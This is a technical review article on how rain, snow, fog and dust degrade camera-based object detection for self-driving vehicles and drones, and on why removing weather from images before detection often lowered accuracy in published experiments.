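# Object detection in bad weather for self-driving vehicles and drones, and why image restoration does not always help

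## How detectors read a camera image, and what bad weather does to it

An object detector is a program that locates and classifies the objects in a camera image. It returns a list in which each entry has a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving vehicles and drones use these lists to steer around obstacles. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which engineers train by fitting millions of internal numbers to example images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. Most of these images show dry weather and good visibility. Rain, snow, fog and airborne dust change the image, and the detector then misses objects it would have found on a clear day.

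In several experiments, detectors did worse on images that a second program had cleaned of weather effects than on the untouched images. Cleaning the image first is an obvious remedy, but how surprising these results are depends on what a detector computes and what people mean by a "restored" image.

### From pixels to boxes

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most detectors pass that grid through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across it in successive layers. Filters near the input respond to edges and texture, and later ones combine these into patterns such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The network outputs a feature map, a coarser grid in which each cell summarises one patch of the image.

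Detectors differ in how they turn the feature map into boxes. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hnewa and Radha, 2020) describes two designs that recur throughout the experiments on rain. Faster R-CNN works in two stages: one network proposes regions that might hold an object, then another crops the features of each region, assigns a class and adjusts the box. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") does everything in a single pass. It divides the image into cells, and each cell predicts boxes for the objects whose centres fall inside it, with a confidence score for each box. Both designs produce many boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the ones that overlap it heavily.

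*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of YOLO trained to give one box per object, so it does not need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes. The developer's own figures are 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics card, depending on the size of the model. An image restoration program that runs before the detector has to be about as fast, or it will account for most of the delay.

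They also point out that in the usual YOLO training procedure, an object smaller than the spacing between grid points may have no grid point inside its box, and then it adds nothing to the training. A pedestrian far down the road or a car below a high-flying drone can be that small. YOLO26 has a rule that ensures such objects contribute to training.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew, called the ground truth. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. That prediction counts as a hit at the common cut-off of 0.5, provided the class is also right,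 but not at a strict cut-off of 0.75. The same shift lowers the IoU much more for small boxes. A 4-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.92 for the 100-pixel box but 0.43 for a 10-pixel box.

A predicted box that matches nothing is a false alarm, and a real object that no box matches is a missed detection. Two ratios follow, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) writes out in the standard way:

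$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{missed detections}}.$$

Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the vehicle's software ignores a box. Suppose a street scene contains five pedestrians and the detector returns six boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
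|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hit | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | hit | 100% | 40% |
| 0.75 | false alarm | 67% | 40% |
| 0.60 | hit | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | false alarm | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | hit | 67% | 80% |

With the threshold at 0.5, four boxes count. Three are hits and one is a false alarm, so precision is 75%. The detector misses two of the five pedestrians, so recall is 60%. With the threshold lowered to 0.25, it finds one more pedestrian but also produces one more false alarm. It misses the fifth pedestrian at any threshold because it never drew a box there.

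Average precision (AP) sums up the whole table, so that nobody has to pick a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a small repair that removes the zigzags. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives it as

$$AP = \int_0^1 p_{\text{interp}}(r)\,dr, \qquad p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r),$$

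where $r$ is recall and $p_{\text{interp}}(r)$ is the best precision available at that recall or any higher one. In the example it is 100% up to a recall of 40%, then 75%, then 67%, then zero, and the area comes to 68%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

An mAP figure is hard to interpret without its IoU rule. Hnewa and Radha use a single cut-off of 0.5. The scoring rules for COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, average over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, which lowers the scores. Jocher and colleagues use this stricter measure for the 40.9 to 57.5 mAP they report for YOLO26. COCO also scores small objects separately, and the metrics table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* gives the size limit for these as an area of 32 × 32 pixels.

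A further problem, which matters more for vehicles, is that AP depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. If rain lowers every confidence in the table by 30%, the order stays the same and AP is still 68%. But the hit at 0.60 falls below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so recall drops from 60% to 40% and the car misses three pedestrians out of five. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the lost recall, and how many more false alarms this would cause. Missed detections can therefore increase in rain even when mAP is stable, and a higher mAP does not guarantee fewer of them.

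### What rain does to the pixels

Raindrops measure 0.1 to 10 millimetres and fall at up to 10 metres per second, according to *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). The fastest fall ten centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so a drop near the camera leaves a streak. Distant drops appear smaller than a pixel, so they are not individually visible, but together they dim the scene like a thin fog. Drops that land on the lens or windscreen are a separate problem.

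Researchers express these effects as formulas mainly so that they can simulate bad weather. They compute a rainy version of a clear photograph, which gives them a matched pair of images. *Single Image Deraining* (Li, Araujo et al., 2019) sorts the rain formulas into three types. In each, $B$ is the clean background, meaning the image as it would look without rain.

**Rain streaks.** The rainy image is

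$$R_s = B + S,$$

where $S$ is the streak layer, zero almost everywhere and positive along thin lines. Most deraining programs assume this model, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) still states it in the same form. It is a generous assumption. Rain only ever adds light to a pixel, so anyone who knew $S$ exactly could subtract it and get $B$ back without loss (so long as the sum has not saturated the sensor).

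**Drops on the lens.** Here

$$R_d = (1 - M) \odot B + D.$$

$M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside a drop and 0 outside, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $D$ is the blurred or blocked patch that the drop adds. Inside a drop, the term with $B$ is zero, so any background information left there appears only as a blur in $D$, and subtraction cannot recover it. *IG-Diff* (2026), a restoration method for night scenes, uses the same formula.

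**Rain with mist or fog.** The formula combines streaks with a veil:

$$R_m = B \odot t + A(1 - t) + S.$$

$A$ is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera without scattering. *USRNet* (2025) gives its usual form, $t = e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ grows with the density of the fog. For example, a dark coat of brightness 0.2 in front of a wall of brightness 0.6 differs from it by 0.4 in clear air. In fog with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, $t$ is 0.55 at 30 metres and the difference shrinks to 0.22. At 100 metres, $t$ is 0.14 and the difference is about 0.05. The outline is still in the data, but it is so faint that ordinary camera noise begins to obscure it.

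Rain without mist makes a much thinner veil. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) models the share of light that survives as $e^{-0.312\,\rho^{0.67} d}$, where $\rho$ is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and $d$ is the distance. The distance should be in kilometres, because in metres the formula would make moderate rain opaque within a few metres. Over 100 metres, moderate rain of 10 millimetres per hour then lets through 86% of the light, and heavy rain of 50 millimetres per hour lets through 65%.

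Researchers disagree on whether to add rain streaks before or after the veil of mist. Li and colleagues add them after it, so the mist does not dim them, which suits drops close to the camera. *IG-Diff* and *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) add them to the background first and then fade everything together, which fits distant rain better, though real rain includes both near and distant drops.

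Most deraining programs are based on the plain streak model, but that model did not resemble the rain in either set of real images that Li and colleagues collected. In about 2,500 images from cars driving in rain, they judged the effect closest to drops on the lens. Their images from traffic surveillance cameras looked most like rain with mist.

### Snow and dust

Falling snow can hide what is behind it, so addition will not do. Liu, Jaw and colleagues (2017), in *DesnowNet*, mix the flake and the background:

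$$x = a \odot z + y \odot (1 - z).$$

A snowy image can be modelled as $x = a z + y(1 - z)$, where $x$ is the snowy image, $y$ is the snow-free one, $a$ is the colour of the snow, and $z$ is a mask giving the snow's opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1. A blob with $z = 1$ throughout behaves like a drop on the lens, while one with a small $z$ behaves more like a patch of mist. Solving for the background gives $y = (x - a z)/(1 - z)$, which doubles any error in the measured pixel when $z$ is 0.5, multiplies it by ten when $z$ is 0.9, and is undefined when the flake is fully opaque. Liu and colleagues therefore built their network in two parts. One recovers what shows through translucent flakes, and the other fills in the covered spots based on their surroundings.

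Rain and snow also differ in shape. *All-in-One Video Restoration under Smoothly Evolving Unknown Weather Degradations* (2026) describes rain as thin streaks that mostly run in one direction, and snow as larger blobs that are often out of focus. Liu and colleagues add that snowflakes vary in size, shape and path within a single picture, so programs that look for parallel lines fail on snow.

Dust resembles fog at first sight, since both lay a veil that thickens with distance. Si, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark Analysis for Sand Dust Image Reconstruction*, argue that the fog formula nevertheless fails for it. Their reason is particle size: about 25 micrometres for sand dust, against 1 to 10 for fog and at most 1 for haze. Dust also takes out blue and violet light faster than red, so the veil has a colour. In fog the three components of $A$ are roughly equal, and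 in a sandstorm red exceeds green and green exceeds blue. Si and colleagues propose

$$I = (J - A_s')\,t + A_s,$$

where $I$ is the dusty image, $J$ the clear one, $A_s$ the colour cast and $A_s'$ its complementary colour. A dehazing program that expects a grey veil starts from a wrong assumption here, even if somebody corrects the colours beforehand.

To simulate mixed conditions, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* applies the formula for darkness, then the one for rain or snow, then the one for haze. All this simulated weather may not closely resemble real weather. Hnewa and Radha refused to test detectors on synthetic rain because, in their experience, the well-known simulation methods do not reproduce the rain that a moving vehicle encounters.

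### Restoring an image, and grading the result

Image restoration is processing meant to turn a degraded image into the one that a clear day would have given. Deraining, dehazing and desnowing are the kinds that matter here, along with denoising, the removal of random speckle. In principle restoration runs the weather formula backwards. For fog, with $I$ as the foggy image,

$$B = A + \frac{I - A}{t}.$$

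The camera records only $I$, so the program has to estimate $A$ and $t$ as well as $B$. Researchers call this problem ill-posed because many different clear images fit the same foggy one. Dividing by $t$ also magnifies noise, by about seven times for the coat at 100 metres. Current programs therefore learn from matched pairs what clear images tend to look like, and fill in missing detail with what is likely. Li and colleagues used 2,400 synthetic pairs to train programs to remove streaks.

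When the clear original exists, the usual grade is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat B_i - B_i)^2.$$

$\hat B$ is the restored image, $B$ the clear reference, $N$ the number of pixel values and $L$ the largest possible pixel value, normally 255. A higher score is better. On the synthetic streak images of Li and colleagues, the unprocessed rainy images scored 25.95, a typical error of 13 brightness levels. The deraining network DDN raised the score to 29.39, an error of just under 9 levels.

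The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$, by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{C_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}.$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM depends on whether light and dark vary together in the same places in both images, so it can rank programs differently from PSNR. In the streak test, DDN had the best PSNR, but another network, JORDER, had the best SSIM.

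Both scores need a clear image of the same scene as a reference, and Si and colleagues call it practically impossible to photograph a real scene with and without the weather at the same moment. For real rain, researchers therefore use no-reference scores. The best known is the Naturalness Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE), which measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of ordinary undamaged photographs, so a lower score is better. These scores are meant to predict how natural a picture looks to people, but a picture can look natural and still show the wrong thing.

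None of these scores involves running a detector. Hnewa and Radha say that PSNR and SSIM are not viable measures for a task like object detection, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the program produces a 1920 × 1080 frame that is perfect except that it has painted over one distant pedestrian, 20 pixels wide and 40 high, with an error of 100 levels at each of those pixels. The PSNR is still 42 decibels, far above any result in the streak test.

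### The argument for cleaning first

A restore-then-detect pipeline puts a restoration program between the camera and the detector. In the basic version the detector is clear-trained, meaning that it has learned only from images taken in clear weather, and nobody alters it. Hnewa and Radha call this a "natural and intuitive solution". Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Bad weather lowers detection accuracy by spoiling the image.
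2. Restoration brings the spoiled image nearer to the clear one.
3. The nearer an image is to the clear one, the better the detector does on it.
4. So restoring the image improves detection.
5. It improves detection more than the alternatives do.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows the appeal of restoring an image before analysing it. Google's image-labelling service returned "snow", "winter storm" and "blizzard" for a photograph of a winter street. After DesnowNet removed the snowflakes, the labels included "pedestrian" and "vehicle". However, this is a single picture chosen by DesnowNet's developers, and labelling a whole image is easier than drawing boxes around the objects in it.

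Few dispute that detectors do worse in bad weather, and *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (Galshetwar, Hambarde and colleagues, 2025), a survey of restoration for transport, starts from that point. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) locates the damage in fine texture and fine shape, which the early filters of a network respond to. Wet weather also brings reflections off the road, spray and moving wipers, all of which Hnewa and Radha list. These are part of the scene or the car rather than damage to the image, so a program that removes streaks leaves them in place and does not recover any accuracy lost because of them.

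Step 2 can fail when the program does not match the weather. Li and colleagues retrained five programs designed for rain streaks to remove drops on the lens instead. The unprocessed images had a PSNR of 25.40, and four of the five programs lowered it, which means they moved the images further from the clear version. DeRaindrop, a network designed for drops, reached 31.57.

Li and colleagues state step 3 as a working hypothesis: the better the rain removal, the better a detector trained on clean images will perform. This is plausible because such a detector does best on clear images. But making an image closer to the clear one does not necessarily help, because a half-restored picture may contain smooth patches or odd edges that occur in neither clear nor rainy photographs. It is also unclear what "closer" should mean, since restoration can improve an image by several decibels while erasing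 a pedestrian.

If steps 2 and 3 hold, step 4 follows, and step 1 adds only that there is a loss to recover. This makes the argument easy to test. If restoration brings an image closer to the clear one but detection gets worse, step 3 is false for that detector and that measure of closeness. Li and colleagues, who stated the hypothesis, found that almost all the deraining programs they tried lowered accuracy for three of their four detectors.

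The fifth step needs its own evidence, because restoration could help and still be the wrong choice. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) describes the main alternatives as training the detector on real or simulated bad weather, or building the enhancement into the detector and adapting the two together. It says that restoring images before detection generally works less well than direct training, but it makes this remark in a review of earlier work and gives no measured comparison. Restoration's advantage is cost. Training on bad weather takes thousands of rainy or snowy images with every box drawn by hand, which Hnewa and Radha describe as slow and expensive work. A restoration program can learn from synthetic image pairs without boxes, and the manufacturer can keep the detector it has already tested.

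## How much accuracy detectors lose in bad weather

Researchers usually measure how much bad weather lowers a detector's accuracy by comparing its accuracy in clear weather and in bad weather, using the same trained network and scoring rule for both. They call a detector robust if the gap is small. If a detector does nearly as well in rain as on a dry day, even perfect deraining can add very little.

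### Points lost and shares lost

If $A_c$ is a detector's mAP in clear weather and $A_w$ is its mAP in bad weather, the absolute gap is $A_c - A_w$, in percentage points, and the relative gap is $(A_c - A_w)/A_c$. Detectors can rank in opposite orders on the two measures, because one with a low clear-weather mAP can lose a large fraction of it while losing few points.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard-camera pictures from American roads. They then tested the detectors, without adjustment, on images of fog, rain and snow from ACDC, a Swiss collection. One detector, DETR, is a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part. The table gives mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5, in per cent, and the last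 two columns compare the clear score with the mean of the three bad-weather scores.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 10.4 | 17% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 10.7 | 16% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 10.8 | 16% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 5.2 | 9% |
| DETR | 27.9 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 21% |

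DETR loses about half as many points as the YOLO detectors, but it loses a larger share of its score than any other detector. Neither comparison is enough to choose a detector for a car. YOLO11m loses the most points but still scores 51.7 in rain, nearly three times DETR's score.

Mahin and colleagues summarise each detector with a Weather Robustness Index, its average score in bad conditions divided by its clear score. Faster R-CNN has the highest index at 0.80 and DETR the lowest at 0.69. The average includes night driving, where all five detectors lost between 50% and 63%, so the index reflects darkness at least as much as weather. They also report the relative gap for each condition but set negative values to zero, which hides the oddest result in the table, that three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, Faster R-CNN by 4 points.

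### When the scenes change along with the weather

Fog does not make cars easier to see, so the higher scores probably come from other differences between the clear and foggy images. The two sets were taken with different cameras in different countries. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) describe picking 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night, from several days of driving through Swiss towns, countryside and motorways. The foggy images that Mahin and colleagues used contain only 23 buses, yet buses count for a quarter of the mAP. In fog, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 50.8 to 58.2 for buses and from 47.9 to 60.9 for trucks, but fell from 49.5 to 44.8 for people.

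A little notation separates the two effects. Let $A(S, w)$ be a detector's accuracy on a set of scenes $S$ in weather $w$, with $S_d$ for scenes from dry days and $S_r$ for scenes from rainy days. The measured gap is then

$$A(S_d, \text{clear}) - A(S_r, \text{rain}) = \big[A(S_d, \text{clear}) - A(S_r, \text{clear})\big] + \big[A(S_r, \text{clear}) - A(S_r, \text{rain})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of using different scenes, with different streets, traffic and cameras. The second is the effect of rain on the same scene, which is the most that restoration can recover. Measuring the second bracket requires $A(S_r, \text{clear})$, and therefore matched clear photographs, which are practically impossible to get for real rain. For fog in ACDC, the first bracket seems to be negative and large enough to cancel the second.

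The scores for people are based on more objects, and their drop looks more like an effect of weather. YOLO11m scored 63.9 on people in clear weather, 57.3 in fog, 48.8 in rain and 57.5 in snow. Its recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 42% in rain. Its score for cars fell by 5 points in rain and did not fall in snow, while its score for buses fell from 62.3 to 29.9 in rain and 26.0 in snow. Mahin and colleagues attribute the drop for buses to poor visibility and contrast, but a bus is bigger than a car and should be easier to see. The drop may instead be because Swiss buses look different from the American ones in the training images. The snow set also has only 68 buses, so that score is uncertain.

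The rain figures are also in doubt. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images from ACDC without explaining why this is more than the 1,000 that Sakaridis and colleagues annotated.

### Rain within a single collection

Comparing dry and rainy images from the same collection reduces this problem. Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*. They ran seven COCO-trained detectors on 27,365 dry and 2,903 rainy daytime images, all from BDD100K.

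Rain hardly changed the overall scores. At an IoU cut-off of 0.5, Faster R-CNN fell from 39 to 38, and YOLOv8m rose from 31.1 to 31.3. These changes are close to the small clear-to-rain losses that Hnewa and Radha measured earlier. On ACDC, however, the same two designs had lost 19% and 25% of their mAP in rain.

Object size made more of a difference. On the stricter COCO measure, every detector lost 0.3 points on small objects. The detectors generally lost more on large objects, and RTMDet, a fast single-pass detector, fell the most, from 51.2 to 44.8. But they generally did better in rain on medium-sized objects (between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels in area), where YOLOv8x rose from 26.4 to 27.2.

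Brophy and colleagues also sorted the errors with TIDE, a program that corrects one type of error at a time and records how much the AP would rise. Classification errors, where the box is in the right place but the class is wrong, reduced AP less in rain than in clear weather for every detector. Localisation errors, where the class is right but the box fits badly, reduced it slightly more in rain for every detector except DETR. The effect of missed objects showed no clear pattern, and the overall false negative rate fell for all seven detectors. Average recall still fell by about 1%, but that measure also applies strict IoU cut-offs, so looser boxes could lower it even if the detectors found as many objects.

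To look for a reason, Brophy and colleagues compared the pixels of each object with those of its immediate surroundings. In rain, colours were 20% less saturated on objects and 26% less saturated behind them. The background also lost detail, as measured by its entropy (roughly, the number of bits needed to record each pixel), while the objects kept theirs. The researchers suggest that a medium-sized object stands out better against a duller background, whereas rain covers parts of a large one. They call this speculative, and both of their measures of contrast between object and background fell slightly in rain, which does not fit the explanation well. If they are right, however, a deraining program that restores the background detail would remove an advantage.

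The weather labels weaken the result, because "rainy" in BDD100K covers drizzle, downpours, a windscreen covered in drops, and at least one street where the rain seems to have stopped. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only video with intense weather. This difference, along with the change of country and the different training images, may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. COCO contains a little rain, while Mahin and colleagues used only clear days.

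The effect of rain on accuracy seems to depend on how heavy the rain is, so the argument for restoration is too simple when it starts from the claim that bad weather lowers accuracy by spoiling the image. Heavy rain probably does lower a detector's accuracy, especially on people. Everyday rain may barely lower it, and some of that loss is in how well the boxes fit. A restoration program that runs whenever the road is wet will therefore spend much of its time on images in which the detector could already find the objects, and there it can improve detection only slightly and may make it worse.

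### Hidden objects, wet glass and umbrellas

Restoration can address only some of the effects of rain and snow on a picture. Some objects are hidden by a snowflake or dense fog. ACDC's annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image alone, then filled in the rest using the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place. A detector tested against such labels can be penalised for missing an object that nobody could make out in the picture, and a restoration program could only guess at it.

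Ordinary labelling errs the other way, making rain look less harmful to detection than it is. If annotators work from the rainy image alone, they draw no box around a pedestrian hidden by the rain, so missing that pedestrian doesn't lower the detector's score. Sakaridis and colleagues make a related criticism of BDD100K, saying that its pixel-by-pixel labels for bad weather contain errors because the annotators followed the same procedure as for clear images. Using the same procedure for boxes could account for part of what Brophy and colleagues found.

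Restoration has more usable information when fog or distant rain only weakens the contrast. Weaker contrast may be a minor cause of lost accuracy in everyday daytime rain, since Brophy and colleagues measured a small drop in contrast.

Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the ACDC camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it in clear weather. Even a comparison between their matched clear and rainy images would therefore include the effect of the windscreen and anything on it, such as raindrops.

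Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) write in *DAWN* that reflections from wet and icy roads could cause "massive detection errors", but they do not measure any. Brophy and colleagues found that colours shifted towards red in rain and suggest that brake lights reflected off the road may be the cause. Pedestrians also look different in rain because they put up umbrellas and hoods. Even perfect image restoration would leave the umbrellas in the image, so a detector trained mostly on people without them would still struggle.

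Neither study measures how much of the accuracy loss comes from any single cause. That would require images that differ in only one factor, and at present only simulation provides those in large numbers.

### Simulated weather and real weather

In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) added computer-generated fog to clear photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 images. Each car occupies the same pixels in the clear and foggy versions, so any change in accuracy comes from the added fog. Comparing accuracy on the two versions directly measures the second bracket of the formula.

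The drawback of Foggy Cityscapes is its limited realism. The fog is equally dense throughout the scene and always in daylight, and few of the cars have their fog lights on because the photographs were taken on clear days. The same researchers collected Foggy Driving as a check against real fog, but it has only 101 images.

Results on simulated fog may not carry over to real fog. Adapting the detector DA-Detect to simulated fog raised its mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that it scored 20.4 on real fog, no better than the comparison figure of 21.4.

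The makers of simulated weather also choose how strong it is. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tests detectors that look for drones in the sky. Simulated snow lowered their accuracy the most, followed by fog and then rain. Rain and fog together lowered it less than either alone, which would be strange if the strengths were comparable. On the real images of ACDC, rain reduced accuracy more than snow did for four of the five detectors, and fog barely reduced it. Neither ranking establishes which weather is worst in general. In the drone experiment, the losses were larger under the strict IoU measure and varied much more between detectors, so the weather also affected how tightly the boxes fitted, as in the rain analysis.

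Test sets of real bad-weather images are small. DAWN, by Kenk and Hassaballah, is the usual choice because it covers sand as well as fog, rain and snow. It has about 1,000 traffic images found through Google and Bing, with 7,845 bounding boxes. Cars make up 82% of the boxes and people 6%, or roughly 120 people for each kind of weather if they are evenly spread. If a detector finds 60% of 120 people, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so DAWN is too small to measure small differences in pedestrian recall reliably. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* counts 1,027 images in the DAWN release but uses only the 889 with clean labels: 256 of fog, 187 of rain, 243 of sand and 203 of snow.

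DAWN also has no clear-weather counterpart, so *In Rain or Shine* (2022), which uses it to study bias in driving data, took its good-weather baseline from COCO and a similar collection, PASCAL VOC. The measured gap therefore includes differences between everyday photos and traffic scenes, as well as any effect of the weather.

In the most recent results available for snow, from ACDC, detectors lost between 16% and 24% of their mAP. The loss in sand is harder to estimate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* provides the closest evidence. It used a large YOLOv8 model with one confidence threshold for all of DAWN, chosen so that the model would miss no more than 20% of objects. The model missed 25% in fog, the only condition that the paper reports as over the limit. That suggests it missed at most about 20% in sand, but this upper bound doesn't show how much accuracy it lost relative to clear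 weather.

The BDD100K dataset has relatively few images of fog, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (2023) examined VisDrone2019, a large collection of drone images, and concluded that fog appears to be the only bad weather in it. The Nordic dataset adds aerial images of vehicles in snow.

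Some researchers have used real cameras to record artificial weather. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes 1,500 samples recorded in a chamber with controlled fog and 12,000 recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe.

For *WeatherBench*, Guan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used machines outdoors to spray water, artificial snow and haze. They photographed each scene from a tripod with and without the weather and kept 42,002 matched pairs of 512 × 512 pixels, 600 of them for testing. The photographs are real, but the snow is an oil-based substitute, and a machine a few metres away does not fill a street as a storm does. The added realism helped only a little. Three restoration programs trained on WeatherBench scored 0.3 to 0.6 decibels higher in PSNR on other real-world test images than the same programs trained on a mix of older datasets.

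To keep each pair aligned, Guan and colleagues chose still scenes, such as buildings and parked cars, on days with almost no wind. They scored restoration by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a measure of how different two images look to people) but did not run a detector on the restored images.

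## Experiments that removed rain before detection

Measuring what deraining does to detection requires no clear photographs of the rainy scene. Researchers run a detector on a set of rainy images, run it again on the same images after a deraining program (a derainer, for short) has cleaned them, and compare the scores. In the notation used earlier for the clear-to-rain gap, the quantity is

$$\Delta = A(S_r, \text{derained}) - A(S_r, \text{rain}).$$

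Both terms use the same streets, traffic and labels, so any difference comes from the derainer. The argument for cleaning first holds only if $\Delta$ is positive. Two teams measured $\Delta$ on real rain in 2019 and 2020, and it was negative in most of their tests.

### Five derainers and four detectors

Li and colleagues compared derainers, using detection accuracy as one of several measures. They therefore used the detectors as their developers had trained them on COCO, without retraining. For the test, they drew boxes around objects in two sets of real rainy images. The driving set has 2,495 images from car cameras, mostly 1920 × 990 pixels, with 7,332 cars and 1,135 people. The surveillance set has 2,048 images from 154 traffic cameras, mostly 640 × 368 pixels, with 11,415 cars and 2,687 people.

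The study covers six derainers, but the researchers ran the detectors on the output of only five. They left out GMM, a statistical method, because it was too slow for datasets of this size and gave poor results on the part they tried. The other five are neural networks. JORDER locates rain streaks before removing them, DDN works on the fine detail of the image, and DID-MDN estimates how dense the rain is. CGAN trains against a second network that learns to tell derained images from clear ones. DeRaindrop looks for drops on the lens.

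The detectors were Faster R-CNN, YOLO-V3 and two more single-pass designs, SSD-512 and RetinaNet. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Images | Detector | Untouched | JORDER | DDN | CGAN | DID-MDN | DeRaindrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Faster R-CNN | 16.52 | 16.97 | 18.36 | 23.42 | 16.11 | 15.58 |
| Driving | YOLO-V3 | 27.84 | 26.72 | 26.20 | 23.75 | 24.62 | 24.96 |
| Driving | SSD-512 | 17.71 | 17.06 | 16.93 | 16.71 | 16.70 | 16.69 |
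| Driving | RetinaNet | 23.92 | 21.71 | 21.60 | 19.28 | 20.08 | 19.73 |
| Surveillance | Faster R-CNN | 22.68 | 21.41 | 20.76 | 18.02 | 18.93 | 19.97 |
| Surveillance | YOLO-V3 | 23.27 | 20.45 | 21.80 | 18.71 | 21.50 | 20.43 |
| Surveillance | SSD-512 | 8.19 | 7.94 | 8.29 | 7.10 | 8.21 | 8.13 |
| Surveillance | RetinaNet | 12.81 | 10.71 | 10.39 | 9.36 | 10.33 | 10.85 |

Deraining lowered the score in 35 of the 40 combinations. YOLO-V3, the best detector on both sets, lost 1.1 to 4.1 points on the driving images and 1.5 to 4.6 on the surveillance images. SSD-512 changed much less, and its two gains, of 0.10 and 0.02 points, are too small to be meaningful.

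The other three gains were all for Faster R-CNN on the driving images. One was large, with CGAN raising the detector's score from 16.52 to 23.42. Li and colleagues discount this result because Faster R-CNN had the worst overall mAP on the driving set. They take that as a sign that the driving images differ strongly from the detector's training images, and conclude that its scores may be a less reliable measure of how well a derainer works.

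This is a weak reason. SSD-512 did barely better on the untouched driving images, and averaged over all six columns it did worse. On the surveillance images it was by far the worst of the four, yet Li and colleagues do not discount its results. A better reason for caution is that the gain did not repeat on the surveillance images, where CGAN lowered the same detector's score by 4.7 points, the largest loss in the table. The mAP on the driving set also gives 268 bicycles the same weight as 7,332 cars, so a change in one rare class can affect it greatly. Even if the gain is real, it would have been of little use to an engineer in 2019, who could get 27.84 from YOLO-V3 without a derainer.

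Li, Ren and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment in a journal paper, *A Comprehensive Benchmark Analysis of Single Image Deraining*, adding two newer derainers, DAF-Net and STL, and a fifth detector, CenterNet. Almost every derainer still lowered the scores of YOLO-V3, SSD-512 and RetinaNet. But deraining helped CenterNet a little, mostly on the driving images, and CenterNet was one of the strongest detectors in the study. The derainer that worked best with it was DAF-Net on the driving set and DID-MDN on the surveillance set. The researchers kept their earlier conclusion that no existing derainer seems to help detection directly, which is difficult to reconcile with the CenterNet result.

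### Rankings by PSNR, by people and by detection

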